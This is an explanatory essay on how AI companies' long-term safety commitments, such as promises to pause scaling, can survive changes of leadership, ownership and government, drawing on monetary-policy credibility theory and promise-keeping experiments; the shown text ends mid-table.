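# Making long-term AI safety commitments survive changes of leadership and ownership

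## What a long-term safety commitment is and who is gone when it falls due

Companies that build the most capable AI models have promised safety measures that they do not need yet. Typically, a company promises to stop training or releasing models if they become dangerous in some stated way before the right protections are ready. This is a long-term commitment, meaning a promise made now whose demanding part applies only years later or once a stated condition (the trigger) is met. By then, the company may have seen turnover, meaning a change in its executives, directors or owners, or in the government it answers to, so the people who must keep the promise may have had no part in making it.

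Governments faced this problem long before AI companies did, and most of the evidence about it comes from them. Their answers include independent central banks, which set interest rates without instructions from elected politicians, and fiscal rules, which set lasting numerical limits on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Such commitments can outlast the governments that make them. The Research Council of Norway, describing a project on costly long-term policies, notes that successive Norwegian governments have kept to the fiscal rule for the country's sovereign wealth fund, and contrasts this with ambitious climate policy, which often seems to lack credibility.

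### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

AI companies put their promises in safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by late 2025. Nine of the twelve had set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve had also explained how they would update their frameworks, so they all expected to revise them.

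The promises are usually if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the pattern in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In his main example, the capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. A developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this coaching, and may keep it at all only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

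Karnofsky sees such promises as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never. The second group can sign because they expect the promises to require little beyond some testing. This helps explain why the promises spread so quickly, but it also means that some signers may never have planned for what they would do if the capabilities arrived.

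Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). It placed Claude 2, the company's model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that test for early signs of self-replication.

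Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic promised to guard the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) well enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal them. It would release such a model only after expert testers had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If capabilities advanced faster than these protections, the company would pause. Anthropic's later statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

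A trigger works only if the measurement behind it is reliable. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and each time their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing a training run would have needed without recent improvements in method. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that the tests would give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which real danger begins. If danger begins at 60 units, the tests give a warning from 10 units upwards. A model that passes at just under 10 units is tested again by the time it reaches just under 40, which is still below 60.

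The upper end of the scale was much vaguer. In 2023, Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training any level 3 model, so it had yet to specify what was likely to be the most burdensome part of the commitment.

### Three dates and the people between them

A promise of this kind has three dates: the day the company makes it, the day a model reaches the trigger, and the day someone has to carry it out. Anthropic promised its level 3 safeguards on 19 September 2023 and switched them on in May 2025, about twenty months later. Whether a model had reached the trigger by then is partly a matter of judgement. In a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but its staff remained unsure whether they had crossed it. In such cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

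Anthropic described the cost of meeting level 3 as reasonable. A long pause would hurt the company far more, because it would lose sales and fall behind rivals. The pause would also come later, at capability levels that nobody had reached in 2023.

Much can change before a safety commitment falls due, including the government. A new US administration took office in January 2025, and that same month Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

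Anthropic then gained new owners when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance a stated public benefit against the financial interests of shareholders. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, had raised in June. A listing brings in many shareholders who had no part in the promises of 2023 and who mostly bought their shares to earn a return. It need not give them control, since trusts and special classes of shares can reserve votes for chosen holders.

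Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the board could approve changes to any part of the document after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in choosing directors. That power belongs to whoever holds the seats, so a new board that disliked the promise could vote to replace it and comply with the replacement, without breaking the original.

A safety commitment can lapse without a change of chief executive. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, and Dario Amodei, a co-founder, was still chief executive late that year. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies alter their safety frameworks, classes the removal as openly announced.

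### Temptation, successors and new facts

People who discuss broken promises often run together three quite different causes.

A company may be tempted to break a safety commitment even when the people who made it are still in charge. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the time it is announced but no longer best for the same decision-maker when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen without bad faith. Much of what a company gains from a safety promise arrives early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Once they are hired, the company already has that benefit, and when the commitment is triggered, the sacrifice of stopping seems much larger than it did before. The risk to its reputation still gives the company some reason to keep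 its word, but competition pushes the other way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that a laboratory that weakens its standards gives the others a market incentive to follow.

A successor may not feel bound by a commitment, because the new chief executive or government had other priorities all along and regards the promise as somebody else's. Political scientists distinguish this from the temptation to break one's own promise. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) compares regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors and gives two distinct reasons why a government might make an agency independent. The government may want to make its own promises more believable, or it may fear that a coalition with different preferences will replace it and reverse its policies. *Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) ties the credibility problem to decision-makers whose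 own preferences reverse over time.

Alternatively, new facts may have made the promise unwise. The danger may turn out smaller than it looked, or the required safeguard may not work. Anthropic provided for one such case in 2023 with an escape clause, a stated condition under which a company may suspend a commitment without breaking it. The company said it could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, if reckless scaling of AI, by a rogue state for example, made global catastrophe imminent and AI could help in the defence. Escape clauses do not cover most new facts. *Commitment vs. Discretion in Climate and Energy Policy* describes the resulting trade-off for electricity: investors in low-carbon power need rules that last, but nobody knows the future costs and benefits of decarbonisation, so society may gain if policymakers can adjust.

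Research on carbon policy has produced a very similar list. In *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012) trace regulatory uncertainty to strategic interaction between governments and firms, to learning about climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and to political volatility.

The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Concern for their reputation may make a chief executive keep a promise, but only until they leave. A rule strong enough to bind a hostile successor will be just as binding after the promise has become a mistake.

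The causes can be told apart by asking whether someone who favoured the promise at the start, knows everything the decision-makers now know, and gains nothing from breaking it would drop it too. If so, new facts explain the failure. If not, the cause depends on who broke the promise. It is temptation if the people who made the promise broke it, and a successor who did not feel bound if their replacements did.

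Former directors, departed staff without shares and independent experts can come close to this imaginary person's view. The original text also shows which arguments the makers had already considered. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic rejected the argument that rival models might be just as dangerous as its own. To avoid a race to the bottom, it would exclude other companies' language models when measuring how much risk a Claude model added. Suppose Anthropic later relaxed a safeguard because a competitor already sold a similar model. Even if the competitor's product was new, Anthropic would be relying on an argument it had already rejected, which would suggest that temptation was behind the change.

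The test is not always conclusive. A chief executive may stay on while the shareholders change, then give in to the new ones, so that the same person signs both documents under different pressures. Timing is a weaker clue than it seems, because a company that expects a promise to be expensive can drop it well before the trigger occurs.

Companies also leave incomplete records of their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification, and that outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from weakening without a change log or stated reasons. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that, more than two years after companies made promises in 2023, public information still left it highly uncertain what they had done to fulfil them.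 When records are this poor, it may be impossible to determine why a commitment failed.

### Credibility and sincerity

A promise is credible to the extent that an informed outsider should expect whoever is in charge when it falls due to carry it out. Sincerity concerns what the maker intended when making the promise, so a promise can have either quality without the other. A company that resents a safety requirement may still be certain to obey it if a court would otherwise shut its product down. A founder may mean every word and have no way to bind the next chief executive. Brunner and colleagues note that a government can withdraw its commitment if there is no outside enforcement, and that investors, knowing this, are sceptical from the start.

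Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Even an outsider who trusts him completely has to ask who will hold his job by then, and who will decide what Anthropic believes. His recent conduct is some evidence of how he would act himself. On 30 November 2026 he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it, and that the shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. An outsider can fairly conclude that the present chief executive will accept a short delay that investors do not punish. It is harder to say whether he would accept a long and expensive one, and the episode offers almost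 no basis for predicting what a successor would do.

Strong language does little to make a commitment more credible. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord relies on the companies to police themselves, so its credibility depends on whether they will still want to comply when doing so becomes expensive.

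Practical arrangements deserve more weight. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Such reserves would make pausing easier for any chief executive, even one unfamiliar with the policy. The board's power to amend the policy, however, made it easier to avoid a pause.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Anthropic and other AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
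- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first safety framework, including a promise to pause.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies agree in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- **January 2025:** A new US administration revokes earlier federal AI safety requirements.
- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its framework, without the unilateral promise to pause.
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
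- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

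## Models of why promises fail and what can hold them

Most of the theory about broken promises comes from economists who studied inflation. Starting in the late 1970s, they built small mathematical models in which a government announces a policy, people act on the announcement, and the government then decides whether to carry it out. Several of the models' assumptions fit AI companies poorly, but the models are still the clearest way to see why an honest promise can fail and roughly how much a given remedy can help.

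### Why the best plan is hard to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the standard account of time inconsistency. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. People who believed this would build elsewhere, but they can work out that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government's best option will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. The promise fails even though the government's members and aims stay the same and each of its decisions is sensible at the time.

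Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it. But if a government always allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given everything that has already happened and given that future policymakers will choose in the same way. The best plan overall usually fails this test. A promise has much of its effect early, by changing what other people do, and that effect is over by the time the promise falls due. The problem arises even though their policymaker weighs the entire future, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations about them affect people now. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the surprise was finding this problem even in a society of identical households, where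 nobody is greedy and nobody's interests conflict.

An AI company can be in the government's position. Regulators might leave it alone for years because it has promised to pause, but not if they foresee that it will break the promise. A company that cannot bind itself may therefore face regulation sooner, which gives it a selfish reason to want to be bound. In Kydland and Prescott's example, workers who control a government might choose a constitution that forbids them to seize capitalists' wealth, because people who feel their wealth is safe will save and invest more, and wages will then rise.

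"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) recommends simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and recommends making them slow to change. It suggests that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, which would prevent surprise changes. A similar delay on amendments to a safety framework would stop a company from rewriting a promise in the week a model triggered it, though a company that foresaw the expense of keeping the promise early enough could still amend it in time.

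### The inflation model

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the argument into algebra that fits on a page. A central bank can raise employment for a while by creating more inflation than people expected when they agreed their wages. Inflation is also harmful in itself. The policymaker's loss in one period is

L = aπ²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

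- **L** is the loss, which the policymaker wants to make as small as possible.
- **π** is the inflation rate that the policymaker chooses.
- **πᵉ** is the rate that people expected beforehand.
- **a** measures how much inflation hurts. Because π is squared, each extra point hurts more than the one before.
- **b** measures how much good each point of unexpected inflation does.

By the time the policymaker acts, people have settled their wages and πᵉ is fixed. A little more inflation then adds aπ to the loss and subtracts b from it, per unit of inflation, so the policymaker raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. People also know a and b, so they expect inflation of b/a, and the second term of the formula becomes zero. The loss is then a(b/a)²/2, or b²/(2a). If the policymaker could make a binding promise of zero inflation, π, πᵉ and the loss would all be zero.

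Suppose people believe the promise of zero inflation and the policymaker breaks it by choosing b/a. The harm from inflation is b²/2a and the benefit from surprise is b²/a, so the net gain from cheating is b²/2a. This equals society's loss when nobody believes the promise. With a = 1 and b = 4, for instance, distrust produces 4 per cent inflation and a loss of 8, and cheating on a trusting public produces a gain of 8.

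Barro and Gordon then asked whether the fear of losing a reputation could replace a binding rule. In their version, people who have been cheated expect inflation of b/a for one period and then trust the policymaker again. By cheating, the policymaker gains b²/2a now and loses b²/2a in the next period. A loss of 1 next period counts as a loss of q today, where q is less than 1, so the gain always exceeds the punishment and a promise of zero inflation is not credible.

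A less ambitious promise can be. If the policymaker promises a rate p, the gain from cheating is (a/2)(b/a − p)² and the punishment is q(a/2)[(b/a)² − p²]. Both shrink as p rises, but the gain shrinks faster at first, and the two meet at

p = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

When b/a is 4 and q is 0.9, the lowest rate people will believe is about 0.21 per cent. Reputation works quite well here, as long as the policymaker cares about next year.

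Turnover weakens it because, as Barro and Gordon observe in a footnote, a chance of the relationship ending works like a higher discount rate, meaning a lower q. Suppose the policymaker has a 15 per cent chance of losing office each year and does not care what happens afterwards. Then q falls from 0.9 to 0.765, and the lowest credible rate rises from 0.21 to 0.53 per cent. A known final date is much worse. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so the policymaker will cheat then. If people expect that, good behaviour in the period before earns nothing, so the policymaker will cheat then too, and so on back to the first period. A chief executive who has announced a retirement date is in roughly this position, unless something other than their own future in the job holds them to the promise.

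The result also depends on how long people punish a broken promise. Longer punishments enforce better promises, but Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to determine how long punishment will last. Rogoff calls reputation fragile for this reason in a 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*. The same facts are compatible with many stable patterns of belief, including one in which no reputation ever develops.

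### Appointing someone stricter

If reputation is not enough, a government can delegate the decision to a body that cannot easily be directed or dismissed by those who gain from breaking the promise. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who worries about inflation more than society does.

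In Barro and Gordon's notation, a strict banker behaves as if a were a larger number A, and so chooses inflation of b/A instead of b/a. If b never changed, the best banker would care only about inflation, so A would be infinite and inflation would be zero.

But b does change, and Barro and Gordon expect it to be high in recessions and wars, when jobs or government revenue are unusually valuable. Suppose a is 1, b is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and people form their expectations before they know which. The table compares four arrangements, with a negative loss meaning a gain.

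| Arrangement | Inflation when b = 2 | Inflation when b = 6 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government chooses freely each time | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Zero inflation, whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A strict banker with A = 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| The ideal promise, which varies with b | −2 | 2 | −2 |

An unbreakable promise is far better than free choice, but it is not the best of the four because it prevents the government from acting when action is worth most. The ideal promise would allow inflation in bad times and make up for it with falling prices in good times, so that people expect zero inflation on average. Barro and Gordon describe this as investing in credibility when doing so takes little sacrifice. But anyone in office would be tempted to skip the falling prices, and Barro and Gordon show that reputation cannot enforce the ideal promise in their model.

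Appointing a strict banker is a compromise that a government can carry out. In this example the best value of A is a(1 + m²/v), where m is the average of b and v is its variance, a measure of how widely it swings. With m = 4 and v = 4, that gives 5. The less b varies, the stricter the banker should be. Rogoff's own model concerns employment and shocks to supply, but it leads to the same result, that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

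A government could still dismiss the banker as soon as strict policy began to hurt. In his conference paper, Rogoff replies that legislators will complain about the banker but reappoint them anyway, because a strict banker keeps next year's inflation expectations low. This requires only that dismissal take some time. Critics object that the central bank has no real independence, and that a government will overrule it as soon as their interests truly differ. Rogoff takes this objection seriously, but answers that committee hearings and debates slow legislatures down. The objection seems stronger inside a company, where a board may be able to replace the head of safety at a single meeting.

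It is also unclear whether anyone can tell a strict candidate from one who merely sounds strict. Rogoff thinks candidates' careers, friends and past statements reveal a good deal. They may reveal less at AI companies, where a reputation for caution now helps people get hired.

Delegation can be partial. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, distinguish the freedom to set goals from the freedom to choose the means. When they wrote, New Zealand's central bank had a contract with the government that fixed its goals precisely, but the bank chose how to reach them. An AI company could similarly give a safety committee the final word on whether a model has reached the trigger, without letting the committee change the trigger. Debelle and Fischer also conclude from Rogoff's model that a central bank can be too independent. In practice, governments have delegated widely,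 and Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) describe central bank independence as a broad success that has come under threat in recent years.

### Letting the principal overrule at a price

The strict banker's 1.2 per cent inflation may be badly wrong in an extreme case, such as a war or a financial collapse. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model therefore lets the principal, here the government, overrule the banker at any time, at a known cost C. The cost might be a special vote, a public explanation or the loss of some support.

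*Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats 2005) analyzes a closely related game, and its logic also applies to the numbers above. With a = 1, the government would like inflation equal to b. If the banker chooses a rate d points away, the government loses d²/2 compared with its own choice. It will overrule the banker only if d²/2 is greater than C. If C is 50, the government tolerates a gap of up to 10 points. When b is 6, the banker chooses 1.2, the gap is 4.8, and the government does not overrule the banker.

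In an emergency, b might jump to 20. Left alone, the banker would choose inflation of 4, leaving a gap of 16. Overruling the banker would then gain the government 128, more than the 50 it would lose by doing so. The banker can see this and raises inflation to 10 instead. Closing the remaining gap of 10 is worth exactly 50 to the government, so it has no reason to overrule. As Debelle and Fischer summarise it, the banker responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones.

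The government never overrules the bank in this game, but its power to do so changes policy exactly when strictness would do the most harm. Geraats notes that a government might use this power if the bank were unsure what the government wanted. She also shows that the threat raises average inflation, because the bank sometimes gives in to it. Lohmann found that the best C lies between the extremes, because the government would be back to choosing policy itself if overruling carried no penalty, and society would be stuck with the strict banker in every emergency if overruling were impossible.

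Another advantage of a penalty for exit over a written escape clause is that nobody has to list the emergencies in advance. Milton Friedman wanted to write a rule for the money supply into the US constitution. Rogoff, looking back on his own model, remarks that Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that later made the demand for money extremely unstable. In the conference paper, Rogoff says that a government will abuse a vague clause, and that outsiders will struggle to check compliance with a very detailed one. People writing AI safety frameworks face both problems, probably in a worse form, because the systems they are writing about do not exist yet.

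The effect of a penalty for breaking a promise depends on who bears it. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) studies governments that promise to hold their currency at a fixed rate but may change the rate in a crisis. It finds that a fixed penalty on the policymaker personally could lead to the right decisions, but that a penalty on society as a whole could not do so alone. Obstfeld's example of a suitable penalty is a salary cut that goes into the government's budget, which hurts only the policymaker. By the same reasoning, a fine that comes out of an AI company's safety budget would be a poor penalty for breaking a safety promise.

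Obstfeld's main finding is that even with the correct penalty, expecting a devaluation can help cause one. Workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages, which reduces employment and makes devaluing more attractive. Some of the resulting outcomes are much worse than a permanently fixed currency. A pause in AI development could unravel in the same way. If customers expect the pause to collapse into a scramble, they may sign with rivals at once, and each lost contract makes the pause harder to sustain.

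High penalties can also lead people to promise less. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the losses from breaking a commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong ones. A company that knew it would face a heavy penalty for breaking its safety framework might write a weaker framework.

In Geraats's model, the government cannot always tell whether an unusual decision by the central bank reflects the bank's strictness or information that only the bank has. The less the government knows about the economic evidence, the more reluctant it is to interfere. She concludes that countries should give the central bank political independence before requiring it to publish its evidence. The order may also matter for AI companies. Executives will hesitate to overrule a safety team whose test results they cannot judge, but outsiders cannot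 check a promise when the evidence behind it is secret.

A promise can survive a lapse. Halac and Yared, in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, model a central bank facing political pressure that changes over time and that outsiders cannot observe. Extreme pressure can push the bank into a period of high inflation, after which it returns to low inflation. The threat of a high-inflation period helps to sustain low inflation, and the prospect of returning to low inflation keeps the high-inflation period from getting worse. This reasoning assumes that there will be a later period in which low inflation can resume.

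### When somebody else takes over

In the models so far, the same person makes the promise and decides whether to keep it. The simplest way to add turnover is to treat it as a random event. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, assume that policymakers make the best long-term plan they can and abandon it with a constant probability. They call this quasi commitment. Debortoli, Maih and Nunes (2014), in *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Models*, extend the approach to larger models of the economy, but concede that they treat decisions as random events. The approach suits central banks, where a committee usually sets interest rates. As Canetg (2021) notes, committee members serve for a limited time, so later members can overturn what earlier ones promised.

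But a committee replaces its members gradually, and that can help. Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 how an organisation can keep people cooperating even though every member eventually leaves. In his model, members serve overlapping terms. Members in their last period have no reason to make sacrifices, but younger members do, because they will later depend on the efforts of people who join after them, and those efforts will end if anyone stops making sacrifices too early. Because the terms overlap, some members always have this incentive. If all the members left on the same day, none would have it in the last period, and cooperation would unravel as it does for a policymaker with a known final date.

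*Optimal Monetary Policy with Overlapping Generations of Policymakers* (Shamloo, 2010) applies overlapping terms to a monetary committee with older and younger members. Rogoff had mentioned long and overlapping terms as ways to lengthen a central bank's horizon. He added that in many countries the head of the bank holds most of the power, so staggering the other seats achieves little there. The same caution applies to a company with a dominant founder. It also follows that removing many directors at once does more damage than the same number of departures spread over several years.

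In a 1990 essay on corporate culture, David Kreps treated reputation as belonging to the firm itself. Each owner buys the firm's name from the last. Customers will pay more to deal with a trusted name, so the name has a price, and even an owner about to retire has a reason to protect it. Rogoff cites Kreps for the further argument that reputation handles unforeseeable events more flexibly than contracts do. Rogoff also describes a public version of the same mechanism, by Kotlikoff, Persson and Svensson, in which each generation sells a good law to the next, and a generation that has broken the law has nothing to sell.

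Steven Tadelis found a flaw in this argument in 1999. If customers cannot see when a name changes hands, a good name will attract bad buyers as well as good ones. His model has no stable outcome in which only competent firms buy good names, because other firms will always find it worthwhile to buy one and profit from it for a while. The prospect of a sale therefore gives the seller a reason to behave well but guarantees very little about the buyer. A change of ownership at a large AI company is easy to see, but outsiders may not notice that the dozen people who ran its safety tests have left.

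In 1988, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers described a more troubling possibility, that a takeover can be profitable because it breaks the company's promises. Companies rely on promises that no court will enforce. For example, staff learn skills that are useless elsewhere because they trust the company to reward them later. Shareholders benefit from having managers who keep such promises even when breaking them would be profitable, because otherwise nobody would trust the company. But once the staff have done their part, an outside bidder who is willing to break the promises can offer shareholders more than the current share price, remove the managers, and recover the money by not rewarding the staff. Part of what looks like a gain in efficiency is then a transfer from the people who trusted the company.

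In the models of quasi commitment, the chance that a plan is abandoned does not depend on what the plan costs. But if Shleifer and Summers are right, the profit from breaking a promise is itself a reason to replace the people who are keeping it, so honouring a very expensive safety commitment would make a company a more attractive takeover target. How far this applies depends on whether the rules on voting shares and board seats let investors remove the managers.

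A policymaker who expects to be replaced can, however, treat the successor as an opponent and act first. Alesina (1988), in *Macroeconomics and Politics*, wanted economists to study this kind of behaviour. The following year, Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson showed why a conservative government that dislikes public spending might run a deficit if it expects its successor to spend more than it would like. The successor inherits the debt, has to pay the interest, and ends up spending less. In a 1990 model by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, two parties disagree about what to spend public money on. Each borrows more when their tastes are further apart and when it is less likely to stay in power.

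Debt binds a successor without any rule or court, by changing what the successor can afford. But society bears the cost, and the method works equally well for bad purposes. An AI company's leaders could similarly make a pause easier for their successors by setting aside financial reserves, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. They could also make a pause harder by signing long contracts to buy computing power, because a successor who stopped selling would still have to pay the bills.

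### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how temptation, turnover and new facts combine. A company promises a safety measure that falls due in five years. Its cost is not yet known and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. If the company keeps the promise, outsiders gain 18. If it breaks the promise, the person in charge loses reputation, a penalty worth 12 to the person who made the promise but only 4 to a successor, who can blame a predecessor.

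Whoever is in charge keeps the promise if the cost turns out to be lower than the penalty. The maker does so in 12 of 30 cases (40 per cent), and a successor in 4 of 30 (about 13 per cent). With a 15 per cent chance of replacement each year, the probability that the maker is still in charge after five years is 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent. The probability that the company keeps its promise is therefore 0.44 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.13, or about 25 per cent.

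A commitment device is an arrangement that penalises whoever is in charge at the time for breaking a promise, or makes breaking it impossible. Suppose it raises the penalty to 18 for anyone in office. The company then keeps the promise whenever the cost of doing so is below 18, which happens 60 per cent of the time. These are exactly the cases in which outsiders gain more than the company loses.

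The table also shows the average net gain. The net gain is the outsiders' 18 minus the company's cost if the company keeps the promise, and zero if it does not.

| Situation when the promise falls due | Chance that the company keeps it | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The maker is certainly in charge | 40% | 4.8 |
| The maker or a successor, after five years | 25% | 3.3 |
| A successor is certainly in charge | 13% | 2.1 |
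| Anyone, with a penalty of 18 | 60% | 5.4 |
| Anyone, with no way to break the promise | 100% | 3.0 |

Without a commitment device, the company breaks 75 out of 100 such promises. In 40 of these cases, breaking the promise is the right decision because keeping it has turned out not to be worth it. The company breaks another 20 because of temptation, and even the person who made those promises would break them. It breaks the last 15 because of turnover. Turnover's share grows over longer periods, and after ten years the company keeps only about 19 promises in 100.

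In the last row of the table, a promise that nobody can break does slightly worse than the weak promise with no device, because it forces the company to pay as much as 30 for something worth 18. A penalty that is too high is as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. For example, penalties of 12 and 24 both give an average gain of 4.8.

The calculation treats the penalty as money that changes hands, as Obstfeld recommends. If breaking the promise destroyed 18 units of value instead, and the promise were broken 40 per cent of the time, the average loss would be 7.2 units, which is more than the device gains.

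These results depend, though, on the assumption that keeping the promise is worth 18 to outsiders. If it were worth 40, the promise would always be worth keeping, and the unbreakable version would gain 25 on average, compared with 18.6 under the penalty of 18. If it were worth only 5, the unbreakable version would lose 10 on average. People who disagree about how strictly to bind AI companies may therefore accept the whole theory and differ only on how much harm a pause would prevent.

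### Where AI companies differ from central banks

Central banks set interest rates several times a year for decades, so the public can watch them, lose trust and regain it. An AI company may face the most demanding part of its safety framework only once or twice. In Barro and Gordon's model, reputation matters only because of its effect on the next round, so a policymaker with few rounds ahead has little to lose by breaking a promise. They add that if people are unsure what sort of policymaker they face, even a relationship with a known end can sustain some good behaviour, because each decision reveals something about the person who made it. An AI company may earn trust in this way by accepting small sacrifices early, but that would not show whether it would accept a large one.

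Breaking an AI safety promise may also cause irreversible harm. A central bank that breaks its promise causes some inflation and is then punished. If an AI company's broken promise leads to a catastrophe, punishment comes too late to help, and the company may no longer exist. More probably, nothing visible happens, since even a reckless release may turn out well. Outsiders then have no harm to point to, and the company may look sensible for having ignored its own rule. A penalty would therefore have to apply to the breach itself, whether or not it causes harm.

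Punishing a broken promise requires people to recognise the breach. Rogoff argues that a rule must be simple enough for the public to check, or nobody will know when to start the punishment. Statistical offices publish inflation figures, but it is much harder to establish whether an AI model has reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic's own staff could not always say whether a model had crossed a threshold. Barro and Gordon consider a milder form of the problem, in which people cannot fully separate the policymaker's choices from events outside its control. People will then sometimes punish a policymaker who has done nothing wrong. Because such mistakes do harm, the best punishment is probably limited, which also makes it a weaker deterrent.

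Finally, central banks have no competitors that gain when they show restraint. When an AI company pauses, its rivals can take its customers, which raises the cost of keeping the promise. The benefit may also fall, since a rival may release a similar model anyway. Suppose that rivals in the worked example undo half of the benefit, so that outsiders gain 9 instead of 18. The penalty of 18 then forces the company to keep many promises that are not worth their cost, and the average net gain drops from 5.4 to zero. With no device, it would be about 1. A penalty that applied to every developer could restore the original benefit, but a company cannot impose one on its rivals through its own promise.

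## Experiments, surveys and treaty data on promises inherited from a predecessor

The worked example used the assumption that breaking a promise hurts a successor only a third as much as it hurts the person who made it. That figure was invented. Related questions have been easier to study outside companies, and researchers have studied them among students in a laboratory, members of German state parliaments and governments with military allies.

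### Keeping one's own word and keeping someone else's

People cooperate much more in experiments after exchanging promises, and there are two main explanations. They may dislike breaking their word, or they may dislike letting down someone who is counting on them. These motives are hard to tell apart when the person who made the promise also decides whether to keep it, but they predict different behavior when somebody else takes over. A new chief executive who dislikes letting people down would keep a predecessor's promise, because the public relies on it as much as before, while one who cares only about their own word would feel free to drop it.

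Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two motives by swapping people's partners after they had made their promises. In Jena, Germany, 192 students played eight rounds each and never met the same person twice. In each round, a computer put them in pairs, let each person send two short messages, and then picked one of the two at random to be the decider. The decider could take 14 euros and leave the other person, the recipient, with nothing, or choose an option called Roll, which paid the decider 10 euros and gave the recipient a five-in-six chance of 12 euros. Choosing Roll cost the decider 4 euros and gave the recipient 10 euros on average. A promise to choose Roll appeared in 79 per cent of the messages.

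Between the messages and the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new recipient from another pair. Deciders knew whether their recipient had changed, and in 96 per cent of cases they chose to read the new recipient's earlier conversation. Recipients knew only that they had an even chance of facing a stranger, so those who had received a promise had the same reason for hope whether or not a swap had happened. Deciders knew this too. They also guessed how confident their recipient was. On a scale from 0 to 1, their guesses averaged 0.76 without a swap and 0.71 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

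The table shows how often deciders chose Roll.

| | Same recipient | New recipient who had received a promise | New recipient who had received none |
|---|---|---|---|
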